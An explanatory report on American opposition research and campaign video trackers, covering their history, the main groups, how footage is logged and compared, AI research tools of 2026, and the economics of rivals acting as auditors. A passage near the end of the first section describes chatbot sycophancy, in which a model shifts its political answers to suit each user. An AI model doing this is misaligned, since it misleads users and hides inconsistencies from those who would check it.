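# Opposition research and campaign trackers as auditors of candidates, and whether the model suits AI

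## What opposition research and campaign tracking are

Opposition research is the practice of collecting information about a political rival to use against them. In the United States it is a regular paid occupation. Researchers read through a candidate's votes, speeches, public records and old interviews, while "trackers" follow the candidate with a video camera. When the candidate breaks with an earlier promise or says something offensive, the rival's side has proof and can publish it when it will do damage. Researchers also work on local races. KPBS (2007) carried an interview with one who had worked on city council races in "one-stoplight towns".

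These researchers are an odd kind of auditor. Nobody appoints them to the role, and they want the candidate to fail, but they do check whether a politician's statements are consistent over time and across audiences.

### The terms

A tracker is a person whom a rival campaign, party or group pays to record a candidate's appearances. The Los Angeles Times' *Promise and peril of video trackers* (2010) described the job as trailing an opponent "in hopes of catching a gaffe of career-ending proportions". But Will Urquhart, who filmed Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign in Iowa, told Ryssdal (2012), in *Citizens United and the rise of the campaign tracker*, that he wanted a record of everything Romney said, good or bad, and especially anything contradictory. Most trackers only film, but a more aggressive type, the "bird-dogger", jumps out at politicians with loaded questions. WUSF's *When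 Politicians Slip, Video Trackers Are There* (2012) explained that footage of a senator fleeing a camera can go into an attack ad whether or not he answers.

A research book is a sourced file of a candidate's votes, statements and record, organised by issue and line of attack. It can run to 500 pages, according to International Business Times' *Tracking Politicians*. Trackers' footage is useful largely because it can be compared with the book. For example, a clip of a candidate promising to protect pensions is of little use until a researcher finds that the candidate voted to cut them.

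This work turns up several kinds of embarrassment that are easily confused. Suppose Ellen Marsh, an invented candidate, is running for the Senate in a farm state in 2026. Seven years ago, as a state legislator, she voted to raise the fuel tax, and now she campaigns to abolish it. This is repositioning, commonly called a flip-flop, which means changing a stated position over time. In October she promises corn growers that she will keep the ethanol subsidy, and two days later she promises city donors that she will end it. This is an audience-dependent contradiction, which means making incompatible statements to different audiences in the same period. At a county fair, beside a microphone she believes is off, she calls the host town a dump. This is a gaffe, a damaging remark that need not contradict anything else the speaker has said.

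Marsh's change on the fuel tax may be innocent. Prices may have moved, or she may have reconsidered, and some voters will like her better for it. The ethanol promises are much harder to excuse, because she made both in the same week and can keep only one. They are also harder to catch. One well-placed camera is enough to record the gaffe, and an archive of old votes is enough to show the fuel tax change, but catching the ethanol promises requires recordings from both rooms, including the one where Marsh thought she was among friends.

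Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. Rodell Mollineau, then president of the Democratic research group American Bridge 21st Century, told Roll Call (*Republicans Launch Opposition Research Firm*, 2013) that some of the group's best material came from Republicans who pandered to their base in a primary and then pivoted for the general election. This is repositioning, since months pass between the two positions, but the audience also changes, which is presumably why the position does.

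### From binders to cameras

Opposition research in American elections goes back to at least 1800, when Thomas Jefferson's supporters combed through John Adams's records, found statements in favour of a "hereditary president", and put them in pamphlets (Center for Public Integrity, 2008). The modern version owes more to the Nixon White House. In 1971 an aide, Ken Khachigian, proposed that the staff keep standing files on opponents so that they would scramble less after each attack. Researchers worked with the Republican National Committee (RNC), the party's national headquarters, to track every Democratic contender for 1972 and issue a weekly report on each.

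By the middle of that decade the RNC had a Director of Opposition Research, whose name stands on the title page of the Republican National Committee's *Walter F. Mondale Quotebook*. Democrats kept quotations too. During the 1980 campaign Jimmy Carter's headquarters had 25 thick loose-leaf binders of remarks by Ronald Reagan, with a source noted for each, according to Time's *They've Got a Little List*. (Time added that the careful sourcing did not stop Carter's speechwriters from twisting Reagan's words now and then.)

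In 1984 the RNC moved its opposition research from binders to a computer. SNAC's *Republican National Committee (U.S.). Opposition Research Group* describes a group set up inside the Communications Division, under Michael Bayer, with a budget of $1.1 million. The staff gathered voting records, speeches in the Congressional Record, press clippings, interview transcripts and campaign literature on eight Democratic presidential candidates and stored them in a searchable database. The purpose was to find inconsistencies. Researchers could look up a subject and read a candidate's statements on it side by side, rather than having to remember that the candidate had once said the opposite. The Online Archive of California's *Opposition Research Group records, 1960-1984* gives the system's name as Voices for Victory and describes it as both a communications network and a database. Four years later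 the staff had grown enough that George H. W. Bush's campaign had 35 researchers investigating his opponent, Michael Dukakis, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

The start of tracking is harder to date, but trackers were at work by 1994, at least ten years before the date of around 2004 that International Business Times gives for the first ones. This supports The New Republic's claim that they have trailed candidates for as long as there have been camcorders. When Rick Santorum first ran for the Senate in Pennsylvania in 1994, the state Democratic Party hired trackers with video cameras to follow him through factories and community centres. After every event, a tracker wrote a memo for the staff of his opponent, Harris Wofford, according to a Huffington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Santorum's 1994 Oppo File* (2012). When Santorum ran for president eighteen years later,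 Mother Jones' *Rick Santorum in ’94* (2012) used the Democrats' old research to show that he had once wanted to cut the legal limit on a political action committee's donation to a candidate from $5,000 to $1,000.

The best-known early tracker, Phil Press, also worked in Pennsylvania, where he spent six months of 2002 filming Ed Rendell, a candidate for governor. WHYY's *Six months in enemy territory* reports that Press had his tyres slashed, was assaulted by a union member, caught head lice at a motel, and appeared on the front of a local paper under the headline "Casey Spy". He was working for Bob Casey Jr., Rendell's rival in the Democratic primary, so a tracker's employer can come from the candidate's own party.

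The national parties took up tracking in earnest after 2006, when a tracker recorded Senator George Allen of Virginia calling him by a racial slur. Michael Gehrke, research director at the Democratic National Committee (DNC), told supporters in a fundraising appeal that the committee was expanding its tracker programme. The Center for Public Integrity reported at the time that the DNC sent video crews to the early primary states to follow nearly all the candidates in the 2008 presidential race. After John McCain won the Republican nomination, the DNC put raw footage of his appearances, shot by paid staff and volunteers, on its website.

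### Citizens United and the outside groups

Until 2010, parties and campaigns did most of this work. In January of that year the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United v. FEC*, which let companies and unions spend essentially as much as they liked on politics. The ruling opened the way for the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate its spending with a candidate. Groups outside the parties could now afford a large permanent staff for opposition research. The Republican National Committee complained in its *Growth & Opportunity Project* (2013), a review of the party's 2012 defeat, that an earlier campaign finance law, McCain-Feingold, had "hamstrung" parties and that outside groups had grown up to fill the void.

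Republican donors used the new freedom first. Many Democratic donors disliked the ruling and kept giving to candidates, and their party then lost heavily in the 2010 elections. David Brock, a former conservative journalist who had changed sides and founded the media watchdog Media Matters, started American Bridge 21st Century on 23 November that year, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *PAC profile American Bridge 21st Century*. Campaigns & Elections' *Bridge to Somewhere* describes it as a committee that makes only independent expenditures, and so may take contributions of any size if it regularly discloses its donors. Brock paired it with a nonprofit arm that does not disclose its donors.

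American Bridge chose to specialise in research partly because of money. By March 2012 it had raised $3.7 million, about a fifth of what the leading Republican super PAC had, and The New Republic pointed out that research costs far less than television advertising. Mollineau also had a theory from working on Senator Harry Reid's 2010 re-election campaign in Nevada. When Reid's staff tested the more extreme statements of his opponent, Sharron Angle, on voters, many did not believe she had made them. From then on, most of Reid's television ads used recordings of Angle. American Bridge set out to do the same nationally, collecting footage of Republicans courting primary voters and saving it for the general election. By the spring of 2012 it had 17 trackers in the field, according to WUSF, and it gave its material free to allied groups, which could then spend their own money on ads.

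A former aide at the committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns recalled, in the Washington Examiner's *America Rising comes into the spotlight*, that American Bridge had a research department three times the size of the committee's own. In its 2013 review, the RNC urged wealthy conservative groups to hire people to film Democrats, "constantly recording their every movement, utterance, and action", and asked for an outside organisation devoted solely to researching Democrats.

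It got one within days, when Matt Rhoades, who had managed Romney's campaign, launched America Rising in March 2013 with Joe Pounder and Tim Miller, both from the RNC's staff. In its talking points, the group promised to expose opponents for "pandering, flip-flopping, corruption" and more, according to East Idaho News' *Former Romney Campaign Manager Forms Super PAC to Combat Dems*. Checking candidates' consistency was therefore part of the plan from the start, since flip-flopping means changing positions and a candidate who panders to two crowds at once ends up telling them contradictory things.

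America Rising's founders copied American Bridge's model but changed the legal form. Bangor Daily News' *Former Romney, Bush aide to launch group that tracks Democrats for gaffes* (2013) reports that both groups had a super PAC, but America Rising had a limited liability company with clients instead of a nonprofit. American Bridge may give its work to any outside group but may not coordinate with a campaign, while a company that charges market rates can sell the same sort of work directly to the candidate.

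Mollineau doubted that Democrats would give the newcomers as much to film. Miller answered, in International Business Times, that Democratic senators from conservative states, such as Mary Landrieu of Louisiana and Mark Pryor of Arkansas, would say one thing in Washington and another at home. Miller had a commercial interest in that prediction, but the exchange shows that both sides saw the product of tracking as footage that could be used against candidates.

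### Who does the work today

Party committees still hire trackers, in the states as well as in Washington. The Washington Times (2011) reported that both parties in Virginia were hiring trackers for the same Senate race, and Maine's Democrats assigned one to a sitting governor. Campaigns also film opponents themselves, sometimes using interns. In 2012 a Democratic campaign could not legally use American Bridge's footage unless the group had posted it publicly, so campaigns that wanted their own material needed their own cameras. WUSF describes events with several trackers from the same side who are not supposed to talk to each other.

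American Bridge is still the obvious example among super PACs. In January 2026, American Bridge 21st Century (2026) announced that it was publishing online its research books on about three dozen Republican candidates, with an AI tool for searching them. It also no longer leaves the ads to its allies. In June it began a $50 million advertising campaign for the midterm elections, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Democratic group launches ad campaign to help flip control of Congress* (2026). Ballotpedia's *America Rising* reports that America Rising's super PAC filed to close in July 2023, but that the America Rising company was still active in August 2025.

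Private firms are the hardest part of the trade to see. *Top execs leave oppo firm that targeted climate litigants* (Hiar, 2025) describes Argus Insight, a conservative firm with no website that claimed 22 full-time investigators and analysts and had investigated people suing the oil industry. One of its founders, a former RNC research director, has since returned to the committee as communications director. Start-ups have also entered the trade. *How a Startup is Using AI to Streamline Opposition Research*, in Campaigns & Elections, profiles Civly, whose customers hope to get research in minutes that used to take days.

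### Auditors, judges and evidence

All of these groups are adversarial auditors, meaning they gain when the party they check turns out to be at fault. An independent auditor has no stake in whether that party passes or fails. This strict definition excludes an accounting firm that depends on its client for next year's fee, which has some stake in a pass, and a newspaper that wants a scandal, which has some stake in a failure.

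Both kinds of auditor produce evidence for someone else to decide on. This report calls whoever decides the judge, which may be voters, journalists, customers or a regulator. A campaign usually has two judges in sequence, because journalists choose whether to run a clip before most voters can react to it.

A judge who distrusts the auditor needs verifiable evidence, which somebody can withhold but cannot forge without detection. A full recording is the standard example. Mollineau made this his selling point to The New Republic, saying that a reporter has every reason to doubt a Democratic group's attack on a Republican but can watch the raw footage. Charles Homans, who wrote the article, opened it with a charming scene between a candidate and his tracker. He knew about the scene from a snippet of American Bridge's tape, and he admitted that he had no idea what was on the rest of it. He could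 use the footage to check whether the candidate had said the words, but not to find out what the group had kept back.

The same question now comes up for artificial intelligence. A chatbot can shift its political answers to suit the person asking, so that a user who writes like a union organiser gets a warmer account of the minimum wage than one who writes like a restaurant owner. This is called sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, and in politics it can amount to Ellen Marsh's ethanol promises on a very large scale. Most of these conversations are private, and a user who has just read something agreeable has little reason to wonder what the chatbot told somebody else. To find the contradiction, someone has to ask the same question as each kind of user and compare the answers, and they need a reason to make the effort. In politics, a rival has that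 reason. A competing AI company might have it too, or the job might need an auditor with no stake in the result.

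## How a tracking operation turns appearances into evidence

Most of the footage that trackers record is routine and goes into a computer file that nobody opens again, according to MinnPost's *How the tracker became strangest most important job in campaign politics* (2018). Filming, the part of the job that the public hears about, is an early step in a longer process.

### Choosing targets

Tracking groups concentrate on races where a bad clip could change the result. ABC News' *Scenes From a War Room* (2014) describes a planning meeting at American Bridge on the opening day of the Conservative Political Action Conference, where nearly every potential Republican presidential candidate was going to speak. Brad Woodhouse, then the group's president, went through the speakers and picked out Ted Cruz, Paul Ryan and Mitch McConnell, who faced a possibly close re-election race. Woodhouse already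 knew to listen for any attack from Cruz that was hard to reconcile with his vote against relief money after Hurricane Sandy, so that the staff could compare the statement with the record they had.

Tracking operations also drop candidates. Michael Brodkorb, who directed research for Minnesota's Republicans in 2002, told MinnPost that he stopped tracking Tim Penny, a third-party candidate for governor, late in that year's campaign because Penny was no longer worth the expense. Penny's staff later admitted to Brodkorb that they had loathed the trackers, but that losing them was "kind of a punch to the gut" because it meant they weren't going to win.

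An opposition research group can get more for its money in a smaller race. Pat Dennis, the current president of American Bridge, argued in a podcast interview excerpted in American Bridge's *ICYMI* (2024) that a damaging story about a presidential candidate is one of 15 that day, while a story about a candidate for secretary of state might make up 30% of all news coverage of the race. The group applied similar reasoning to its 2026 advertising, passing over the Senate races in Maine, North Carolina and Texas because it did not expect them to lack resources, WTOP reported. In Arizona, trackers now turn up in state legislative contests and heated city races, according to Arizona Agenda, a local politics newsletter.

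### Finding the candidate and filming

A tracker has to know where the candidate will be. Candidates in Arizona don't usually list their speaking events on their websites any more, so a tracker needs enough local knowledge to guess which party meeting or business lunch the candidate will attend next. American Bridge keeps a calendar, TrackerBase, of every event it has tracked or plans to track. American Bridge says a partner organisation can subscribe to emailed reports on one target, or log in and search past and future reports on the targets assigned to it.

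Scheduling became easier for a while in 2020, when the pandemic moved campaigns online and one tracker could attend events at opposite ends of a state on the same day. Morning Consult's *COVID-19 Made It Harder to Campaign, but It's Been a Boon* reports that Bradley Beychok of American Bridge said the group had covered more than 1,600 Republican events in the first months. He also claimed hundreds of thousands of hours of footage, which can't be right, because even 200,000 hours would be about 125 hours per event.

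Once inside, the tracker is supposed to stand at the back and just film. American Bridge's trackers don't shout questions or provoke the candidate, and The New Republic compared their footage to a feed from C-SPAN, the channel that broadcasts Congress unedited. The group keeps its footage dull so that journalists will trust it. Tim Miller of America Rising also told his trackers to be "a fly on the wall", according to Ballotpedia's *Presidential campaign trackers and opposition researchers, 2016*. If a tracker baits a candidate into an outburst, viewers can reasonably blame the tracker.

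In practice, a tracker may only film an event while the organisation that sent them takes a more active part. Gina Countryman, a veteran of Republican campaigns in Minnesota, told MinnPost that it is better to have your tracker film while somebody else questions the candidate. One American Bridge job listing in Arizona asked the tracker to film events, log footage, compile reports and organise "bird-dogging volunteers", who confront candidates. Morning Consult reported that America Rising was known for peppering candidates with unflattering questions.

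A good tracker also needs a good memory. Brodkorb followed Senator Paul Wellstone in 1996 and by the end knew his speeches by heart, so he noticed any change in the wording. He also wanted video from both Mankato, a small city, and Minneapolis, because candidates tend to take slightly different positions in each. Candidates can prevent the comparison by keeping trackers out of either event.

### Uploading, transcribing and tagging

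Trackers send their footage to headquarters in Washington with a detailed daily report on what the candidate said. Staff there look for anything they can use immediately and archive the rest. ABC News also saw five "media monitors" in their twenties at headquarters who spent their days watching assigned Republicans on television.

American Bridge's archive, the Vault, holds 15 years of tracker and broadcast footage. Each item has information about the candidate, a summary of the event, a date and an automatic transcript. In 2013 the group was still making its database searchable by keyword, according to International Business Times. It told Fox 5 in *Political trackers record candidates and hope for ammo* (2018) that it had covered more than 10,000 events in that election cycle. If each lasted an hour, one person would need about five years of full-time work to watch them all. With transcripts,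 a researcher can search for "Social Security", read the results and watch only the relevant minutes of footage.

The number of people doing this grew quickly and then levelled off. In early 2012, The New Republic counted 16 trackers and 20-odd researchers at American Bridge. By March 2014 the group had 42 trackers. In September 2018 a spokesperson told MinnPost that it had more than 40, working on 75 races, but Fox 5 reported 35 full-time trackers that year, so the higher figure may include part-timers. America Rising relied much more on part-timers, with over 200 of them and 25 full-time trackers in 2018. Later counts are hard to find, and they would be a weaker measure of capacity because online events and automatic transcripts now let each tracker cover more.

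### Compiling the research book

Researchers compile a candidate's past record to supplement what trackers record the candidate saying now. Some of this research is still done in person. In September 2015 researchers for Right to Rise USA, a super PAC supporting Jeb Bush, travelled to a library in Westerville, Ohio, to read the papers of John Kasich, a rival for the Republican nomination.

Researchers can also ask the government for records. Law Street Media's *Inside the Republican FOIA Oppo Research on Graham Platner* describes three requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask federal agencies for documents. Platner, a Democrat, worked as a security contractor in Afghanistan in 2018. Six days after he entered the 2026 Senate race in Maine, a researcher at the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which runs the party's Senate campaigns, asked the State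 Department for records of that work. The department closed the request within two weeks. A second researcher made nearly the same request in January. Both researchers asked for almost everything and treated Platner as a federal employee, which he had not been. In March a private firm, Fulcrum Intel, filed a much better request that named the contract he had worked under and asked for personnel rosters, incident reports and use-of-force reports.

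Platner had often told audiences that he quit the job because he was disillusioned, and the researchers seem to have been checking that story against the official files. It is not known whether they learned anything. His campaign later collapsed over other parts of his past, which reporters had been examining through interviews and old social media posts.

Miller described an older Republican model in which "research guys in the basement" wrote the book and handed the finished copy to the press team, who handed it to the people making the ads. He told Campaigns & Elections in 2013 that America Rising planned to keep its books online instead, so that staff could update a chapter when news broke and clients would see the change immediately.

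A remark by Mitt Romney in January 2012 shows how much the research book can add. Romney said he received speakers' fees from time to time, "but not very much". An American Bridge tracker filmed him, as did several news organisations, but American Bridge also had a large research book on Romney, which listed his speaking income over one 12-month period as $374,327.62. Within hours the group was circulating a video that combined the remark, the sum and the sound of a cash register. The video made the evening news, and more than 100 local NBC stations played part of it the next morning.

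### Matching statements

The Romney case was easy because somebody remembered the number. Finding two contradictory statements is harder, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of statements.

Suppose researchers have collected 400 statements by Ellen Marsh, the invented Senate candidate from the previous section. Comparing each statement with every other means checking 400 × 399 ÷ 2 = 79,800 pairs (we divide by two because 400 × 399 counts each pair twice). At one minute per pair, this would take one researcher 1,330 hours, or about 33 working weeks.

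Now suppose the researchers sort the statements by issue and end up with 20 issues of 20 statements each. Each issue contains 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs, which makes 3,800 pairs in total. The same researcher would compare them all in about 63 hours. Sorting also reduces the daily work, because when Marsh says something new about ethanol, the researcher compares it with 20 earlier statements rather than 400.

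Sorting statements by issue means that nobody checks the other 76,000 pairs. Most of them aren't worth checking, because a remark about fishing rights can't contradict one about school lunches. But Marsh might promise one audience a balanced budget and another a large new highway programme, and if the researchers file these promises under "deficit" and "transport", nobody will compare them. The researchers can file a statement under more than one issue, but then they have more pairs to check.

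Sorting by issue finds pairs that conflict, but it doesn't show what kind of conflict they are. For this the researchers need the date and the audience. Here are five entries from Marsh's file:

| Date | Audience | Issue | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | State legislature (a vote) | Fuel tax | Raise it |
| May 2026 | Party dinner | Fuel tax | Abolish it |
| 6 October 2026 | Corn growers | Ethanol subsidy | Keep it |
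| 8 October 2026 | City donors | Ethanol subsidy | End it |
| 13 October 2026 | Farm bureau lunch | Ethanol subsidy | Keep it |

The fuel tax entries are seven years apart. If Marsh has taken the new side with every audience since the change, this is repositioning. The ethanol entries of 6 and 8 October are two days apart and the audiences have opposite interests, which suggests an audience-dependent contradiction. Those two entries alone don't quite prove it, because Marsh could have changed her mind on 7 October. The entry of 13 October makes that very hard to believe, because she would have to have changed her mind twice in a week, each time in favour of the people in front of her.

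A researcher who finds that a candidate has made conflicting statements to two audiences should check whether the candidate later returned to the first position in front of the first audience. This takes at least three recordings, which a campaign may not have. The researcher also has to decide how close together statements must be to count as the same period. A limit of a week would miss a candidate who visits growers once a month, while a limit of a year would catch some honest changes of mind.

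The audience is probably the hardest of these tags to get right. In describing the Vault, American Bridge lists the candidate, the date, an event summary and a transcript, and says the list is incomplete. It doesn't mention a separate entry for the audience, although a summary would normally include who was there. A researcher who wants to sort by audience needs more than the venue's name, because the same hotel ballroom can host growers one day and donors another.

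People in the trade claim to look for differences in what candidates tell different audiences. William Davis, research director for Minnesota's Democrats, said candidates may tell you something very different from what they tell "their people in Wabasha", a small town on the Mississippi. Dennis said many Republicans speak differently to Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' group, than to residents of a nursing home. Both were promoting their work as much as describing it, but their comments suggest that comparing audiences is an intended part of the job.

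### Checking context

A pair that seems to conflict may turn out to be consistent. Marsh may have told the donors that she would end the subsidy "once corn prices recover", and she may have told the growers the same thing ten minutes after the sentence in the file. Her 2019 vote on the fuel tax may have been a vote for a large bill that also repaired the state's bridges. To find out, a researcher has to watch the rest of the recording and read the bill.

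ABC News saw a quick version of such a check. At 9:49 a.m., Kelli Farr, American Bridge's tracking director, emailed the communications director, Gwen Rocco, about Ryan's comments on free school lunches. Rocco asked, "is that what he just said?", and the two conferred before using the comments. They were checking that the quotation was accurate, which is the minimum. A group that publishes a false quotation will embarrass itself as soon as someone plays the tape. It risks much less by leaving out a qualification, and clips that mislead in this way are a long-standing complaint about tracking.

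Journalists are supposed to provide another check. Arizona Agenda notes that a good news outlet independently verifies any research a campaign gives it, but that reporters have less and less time to vet candidates themselves. The New Republic observed in 2012 that fewer journalists were attending campaign events and that operatives with cameras could supply what the press had missed. If no reporter was in the room, the tracker's recording may be the only one available for checking the clip.

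### Deciding when and through whom to release

For the 2014 conference, Woodhouse planned to have staff quickly send video of any obvious controversy to their media list. If no speaker caused one, they would cut the best moments into what he called a "compilation of crazy". But the group was mainly collecting material for later. Its research director, Steven D'Amico, had worked on the 2006 campaign against George Allen, in which a single slur on camera upended the race. He said you can't count on such moments, and told ABC News, "It's more about remembering."

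Another Romney clip became useful only later. During the 2012 primaries, an American Bridge tracker filmed him saying that illegal immigrants came to the United States for a "free deal". The remark attracted little attention at the time, but Priorities USA Action, a super PAC supporting Barack Obama, and a large labour union later used the clip in Spanish-language ads to reach the people most likely to resent it. Sarah Dolan of America Rising said in 2020 that most events produce nothing, but that issues change over a two-year campaign, and a group with a complete record can go back and find what a candidate said about an issue before it drew attention.

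Research can reach the public through a reporter, the group's own channels or an advertisement. Reporters can add their own findings. In August 2011 American Bridge circulated a clip of Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, complaining that nearly half of Americans paid no income tax. Three days later The Wall Street Journal opened a long article with the quotation and widened the story to the whole Republican field, adding a similar remark by Michele Bachmann and others by Romney.

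A group that publishes its footage loses control over who uses it. In Georgia in 2020, Republican Senator Kelly Loeffler's campaign used video that American Bridge had recorded to attack her main Republican rival, Doug Collins. Groups sometimes intend their research for specific people rather than the public. After the 2024 election, American Bridge (2024) said it would share its research on Donald Trump's potential appointees with the press, the senators who would vote on them, and "the targets themselves".

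### Who pays, and how groups share research

American Bridge is funded by donations. Its two arms together raised around $17 million during the 2012 election cycle, and by late November 2020 its super PAC had raised nearly $76 million for the 2020 cycle, largely from major Democratic donors and labour unions. About $51 million of this went on advertising against Trump, so the total is a poor guide to what research costs. Because donors fund the work, the group gains when more people use it, even if they pay nothing.

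Campaigns & Elections reported that America Rising sells its research instead, and that its founders planned to offer subscriptions to a video library. By the end of June 2013, the for-profit arm had taken in just $22,000, although Miller said it didn't start raising money in earnest until July.

Ballotpedia notes that America Rising, as a private company, does not have to disclose its finances. But its customers include political committees, which have to report what they spend, so their filings show part of the company's income. The Federal Election Commission's *First General Counsel's Report* lists a payment of $27,709 from the NRSC for research in January 2021. Law Street Media added up more recent filings and found that campaigns and other organisations had paid America Rising and its offshoots $2.5 million since the start of 2025. Between January 2025 and May 2026, political committees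 paid its competitor Argus Insight $918,600, most of it from the Republican National Committee, and paid Fulcrum Intel $572,663. These sums are modest for American campaigns, though they leave out payments from any corporate clients.

Matt Wall, who now owns America Rising, came from one of its customers, the NRSC. Maverick PAC's *Matt Wall*, an undated biography, lists him as the NRSC's deputy executive director, a job in which he oversaw research and other departments. It is unclear when he bought the company. The reported date is January 2025, but the news that he was leading it appeared only in January 2026, so someone may have got the year wrong.

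The two groups also deal with the coordination rules differently. A research book is worth money, so a super PAC that privately gave one to a campaign would in effect be making a large donation and working with the candidate. American Bridge avoids this problem by publishing its material, so a campaign can take a clip from YouTube like anybody else. America Rising charges market rates, and a campaign that pays in full for a research book has received no gift, just as it receives none when it pays a printer.

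Selling research lets a campaign and its outside supporters work from the same file without talking to each other. In 2014 Dan Sullivan's Senate campaign in Alaska and an outside group aligned with it used identical research from America Rising. Miller defended this by saying that everyone paid for the same information and "nobody's discussing how they want to deploy that information". This may well satisfy the rule, but two organisations that read the same list of an opponent's weaknesses will often attack the same one. Enforcement was also weak. Larry Noble, a former general counsel of the Federal Election Commission, said at the time that its three Democrats and three Republicans often deadlocked over whether to open an investigation.

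How a group is funded affects its reasons to publish. A company has to keep some material for paying customers, though America Rising also passed material to reporters. One of its consultants told MinnPost that once information is public "it can be used in ads". A donor-funded group has less to lose by giving everything away, and in 2026 American Bridge largely did so.

### The AI tools of 2026

On 27 January 2026, American Bridge 21st Century put its research on Republican candidates online in a collection called Research Books. Its announcement gives the number of candidates at launch as 37 but names only 36, and it places Michael Whatley, who was running for the Senate in North Carolina, in South Carolina. Anyone can read the files on the site or download them as Word documents, and programmers can get the data from GitHub, a code-sharing site.

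The collection comes with an AI tool called Research Agent, which answers users' questions by searching the group's databases and summarizing the relevant passages, with links to the original sources. Users can also connect their own chatbot to the files through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving AI models access to outside data. The announcement warns that chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT "hallucinate" and "misunderstand context" on their own, and says the group has "fixed that" by giving them direct access to the research.

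This is only partly convincing. A chatbot that can read the file on a candidate's votes is less likely to invent a vote, and the links let a user check the summary. But a model can misread a document it has been given, and if the research book omits the reason for a vote, the model can't learn it there. Some Democrats also can't use the connection. The Democratic National Committee has barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, the two chatbots named in the announcement, though it allows Google's Gemini, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026).

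Civly, the start-up mentioned in the previous section, automates the collecting as well. It searches property and criminal records, campaign finance data and social media histories, and can produce a traditional research book. Its founder, Dan Barkhuff, a former Navy officer who also started an anti-Trump super PAC, is proudest of its speed. He told Campaigns & Elections that when an opponent posts on X, Civly can identify the post and write an attack ad script within minutes. He said everything it finds comes with a source, and that customers can choose which sources count, for example by excluding blogs. Local and state candidates have signed up. A competing product, RivalMind AI, automates the production of candidate dossiers, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*.

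These tools take over much of the reading, searching, summarising and drafting. Their makers say less about what people still have to do. Barkhuff named no step that a person must do, and his example of going from a post to an ad script in minutes leaves little time for anyone to check the context. American Bridge still sends trackers to events and leaves the choice of message to the user. It instructs users of *MAGAFiles*, its toolkit of research on the Trump administration, to pick a topic, take the cited videos and facts, and put them in an ad, pitch or post. Wall has called AI the future of the field but said that people will still be needed for their "political instinct", which he has an obvious interest in saying because his company sells human research.

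A computer seems well suited to comparing every statement with every other. At one second per pair, a program could compare Marsh's 79,800 pairs in about 22 hours, without anyone sorting the statements by issue first, and it might find the contradiction between the balanced budget and the highway programme. But American Bridge describes Research Agent as a tool that answers questions, so a user still has to suspect a contradiction before asking about it.

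## The case for rivals as auditors

A candidate has no reason to tell voters the worst about herself before an election, but her opponent does, because he wins if she loses. His donors will pay for the researchers and cameras, so nobody else has to appoint or fund him. His research book lists what her advertising leaves out.

John Geer, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, has made this case in a book, op-eds and interviews. In *Those negative ads are a positive thing* (Vanderbilt, 2008), he argued that candidates happily describe their strengths but "just won't tell us about their weaknesses", so their opponents have to. In 2004, for example, John Kerry described himself as a supporter of tax cuts, and George W. Bush's campaign had to bring up the many times Kerry had supported tax increases.

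An opponent can also correct a boast that is accurate but misleading. In *Accentuate the Negative*, Geer told WNYC Studios about a 1988 ad in which Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, took credit for balancing ten budgets in a row. The state's constitution requires a balanced budget, so any governor would have done the same. A voter who saw only the ad would have thought Dukakis unusually careful with money.

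The need to pay trackers is less obvious, but they can catch contradictions that spectators with phones would probably miss. Carl Forti, political director of the Republican super PAC American Crossroads, doubted the need in 2011. The New Republic quoted him as saying that in the age of phone cameras, "everybody thinks of themselves as a tracker". But spectators will mostly catch gaffes. They have little reason to film the dull half of a speech, keep the video for two years, or compare it with a vote from 2019, and that is usually how a contradiction comes to light.

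Geer also thinks democracy depends on this kind of criticism, because voters can't sensibly replace a government unless somebody out of power explains what is wrong with it. He points to the opponents of the US Constitution in the 1780s. By one estimate, 90% of their statements were attacks on it, and the country got the Bill of Rights as a result.

Rivals have a motive to investigate each other, but that doesn't mean voters will end up with the truth, since each side will still hide whatever hurts it.

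### How opposed interests bring out the evidence

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when a judge who depends on people with a stake in the decision will learn everything relevant. These people can withhold evidence but can't forge it, because it is verifiable.

Suppose first that only Marsh can disclose her record on farm support, and that she must either publish all of it or say nothing. The record deserves a score between 0 and 10, and as far as voters know, every score is equally likely, so at first they expect a 5. If her score is above 5, she will publish, so a shrewd voter who hears nothing concludes that it is below 5 and guesses 2.5. But then Marsh would also publish a 4, because a 4 is better than an assumed 2.5. Silence now means a score below 2.5, and the voter guesses 1.25. If voters keep reasoning like this, Marsh never gains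 from silence, and they learn her record without an opponent's help. This is why Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the judge is sophisticated and well informed.

Most voters don't think like this. To do so, they would need to know that the record exists, that Marsh could have published it, and what she would want it to show. Mattes and Redlawsk (2015) argue that many voters are politically naive and unlikely to make inferences about candidates' positions. A naive voter infers nothing from Marsh's silence and still expects a 5, so if she deserves a 2, she gains three points by keeping quiet.

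When Marsh has an opponent who knows her record and wants her score to look low, he publishes a score of 2 and she publishes a score of 8. If the score is 5, neither needs to publish it, because voters already believe it. Naive voters always end up with the right answer without having to interpret anyone's silence. For this to work, according to the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, someone who can prove the truth must want it known, whatever it is. The same thing happens with a mixed record. If Marsh cast six votes that helped farmers and four that hurt them, she will advertise the six and he will advertise the four, so voters will hear about all ten.

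This is probably the best theoretical argument for rivals as auditors, because it doesn't require either of them to be fair. It does rest on several assumptions:

- **Forgery is too risky or expensive.** Vaccari (2023) notes that a judge can rely on well-informed rivals when misreporting is prohibitively expensive, but that in many situations people can misreport at a reasonable cost.
- **The two sides already have the evidence.** An opponent who never heard about Marsh's dinner with the city donors can't tell anyone what she promised there.
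- **They disagree about whether the fact should come out.** If Marsh and her opponent both took money from the same ethanol company, neither gains by mentioning it.
- **They can publish everything, and voters will see it.** In practice, an ad lasts 30 seconds and many voters leave the room.
- **Voters understand the evidence once they have it.** Competition saves them from having to interpret silence, but they still have to work out what a vote on a 900-page bill meant.

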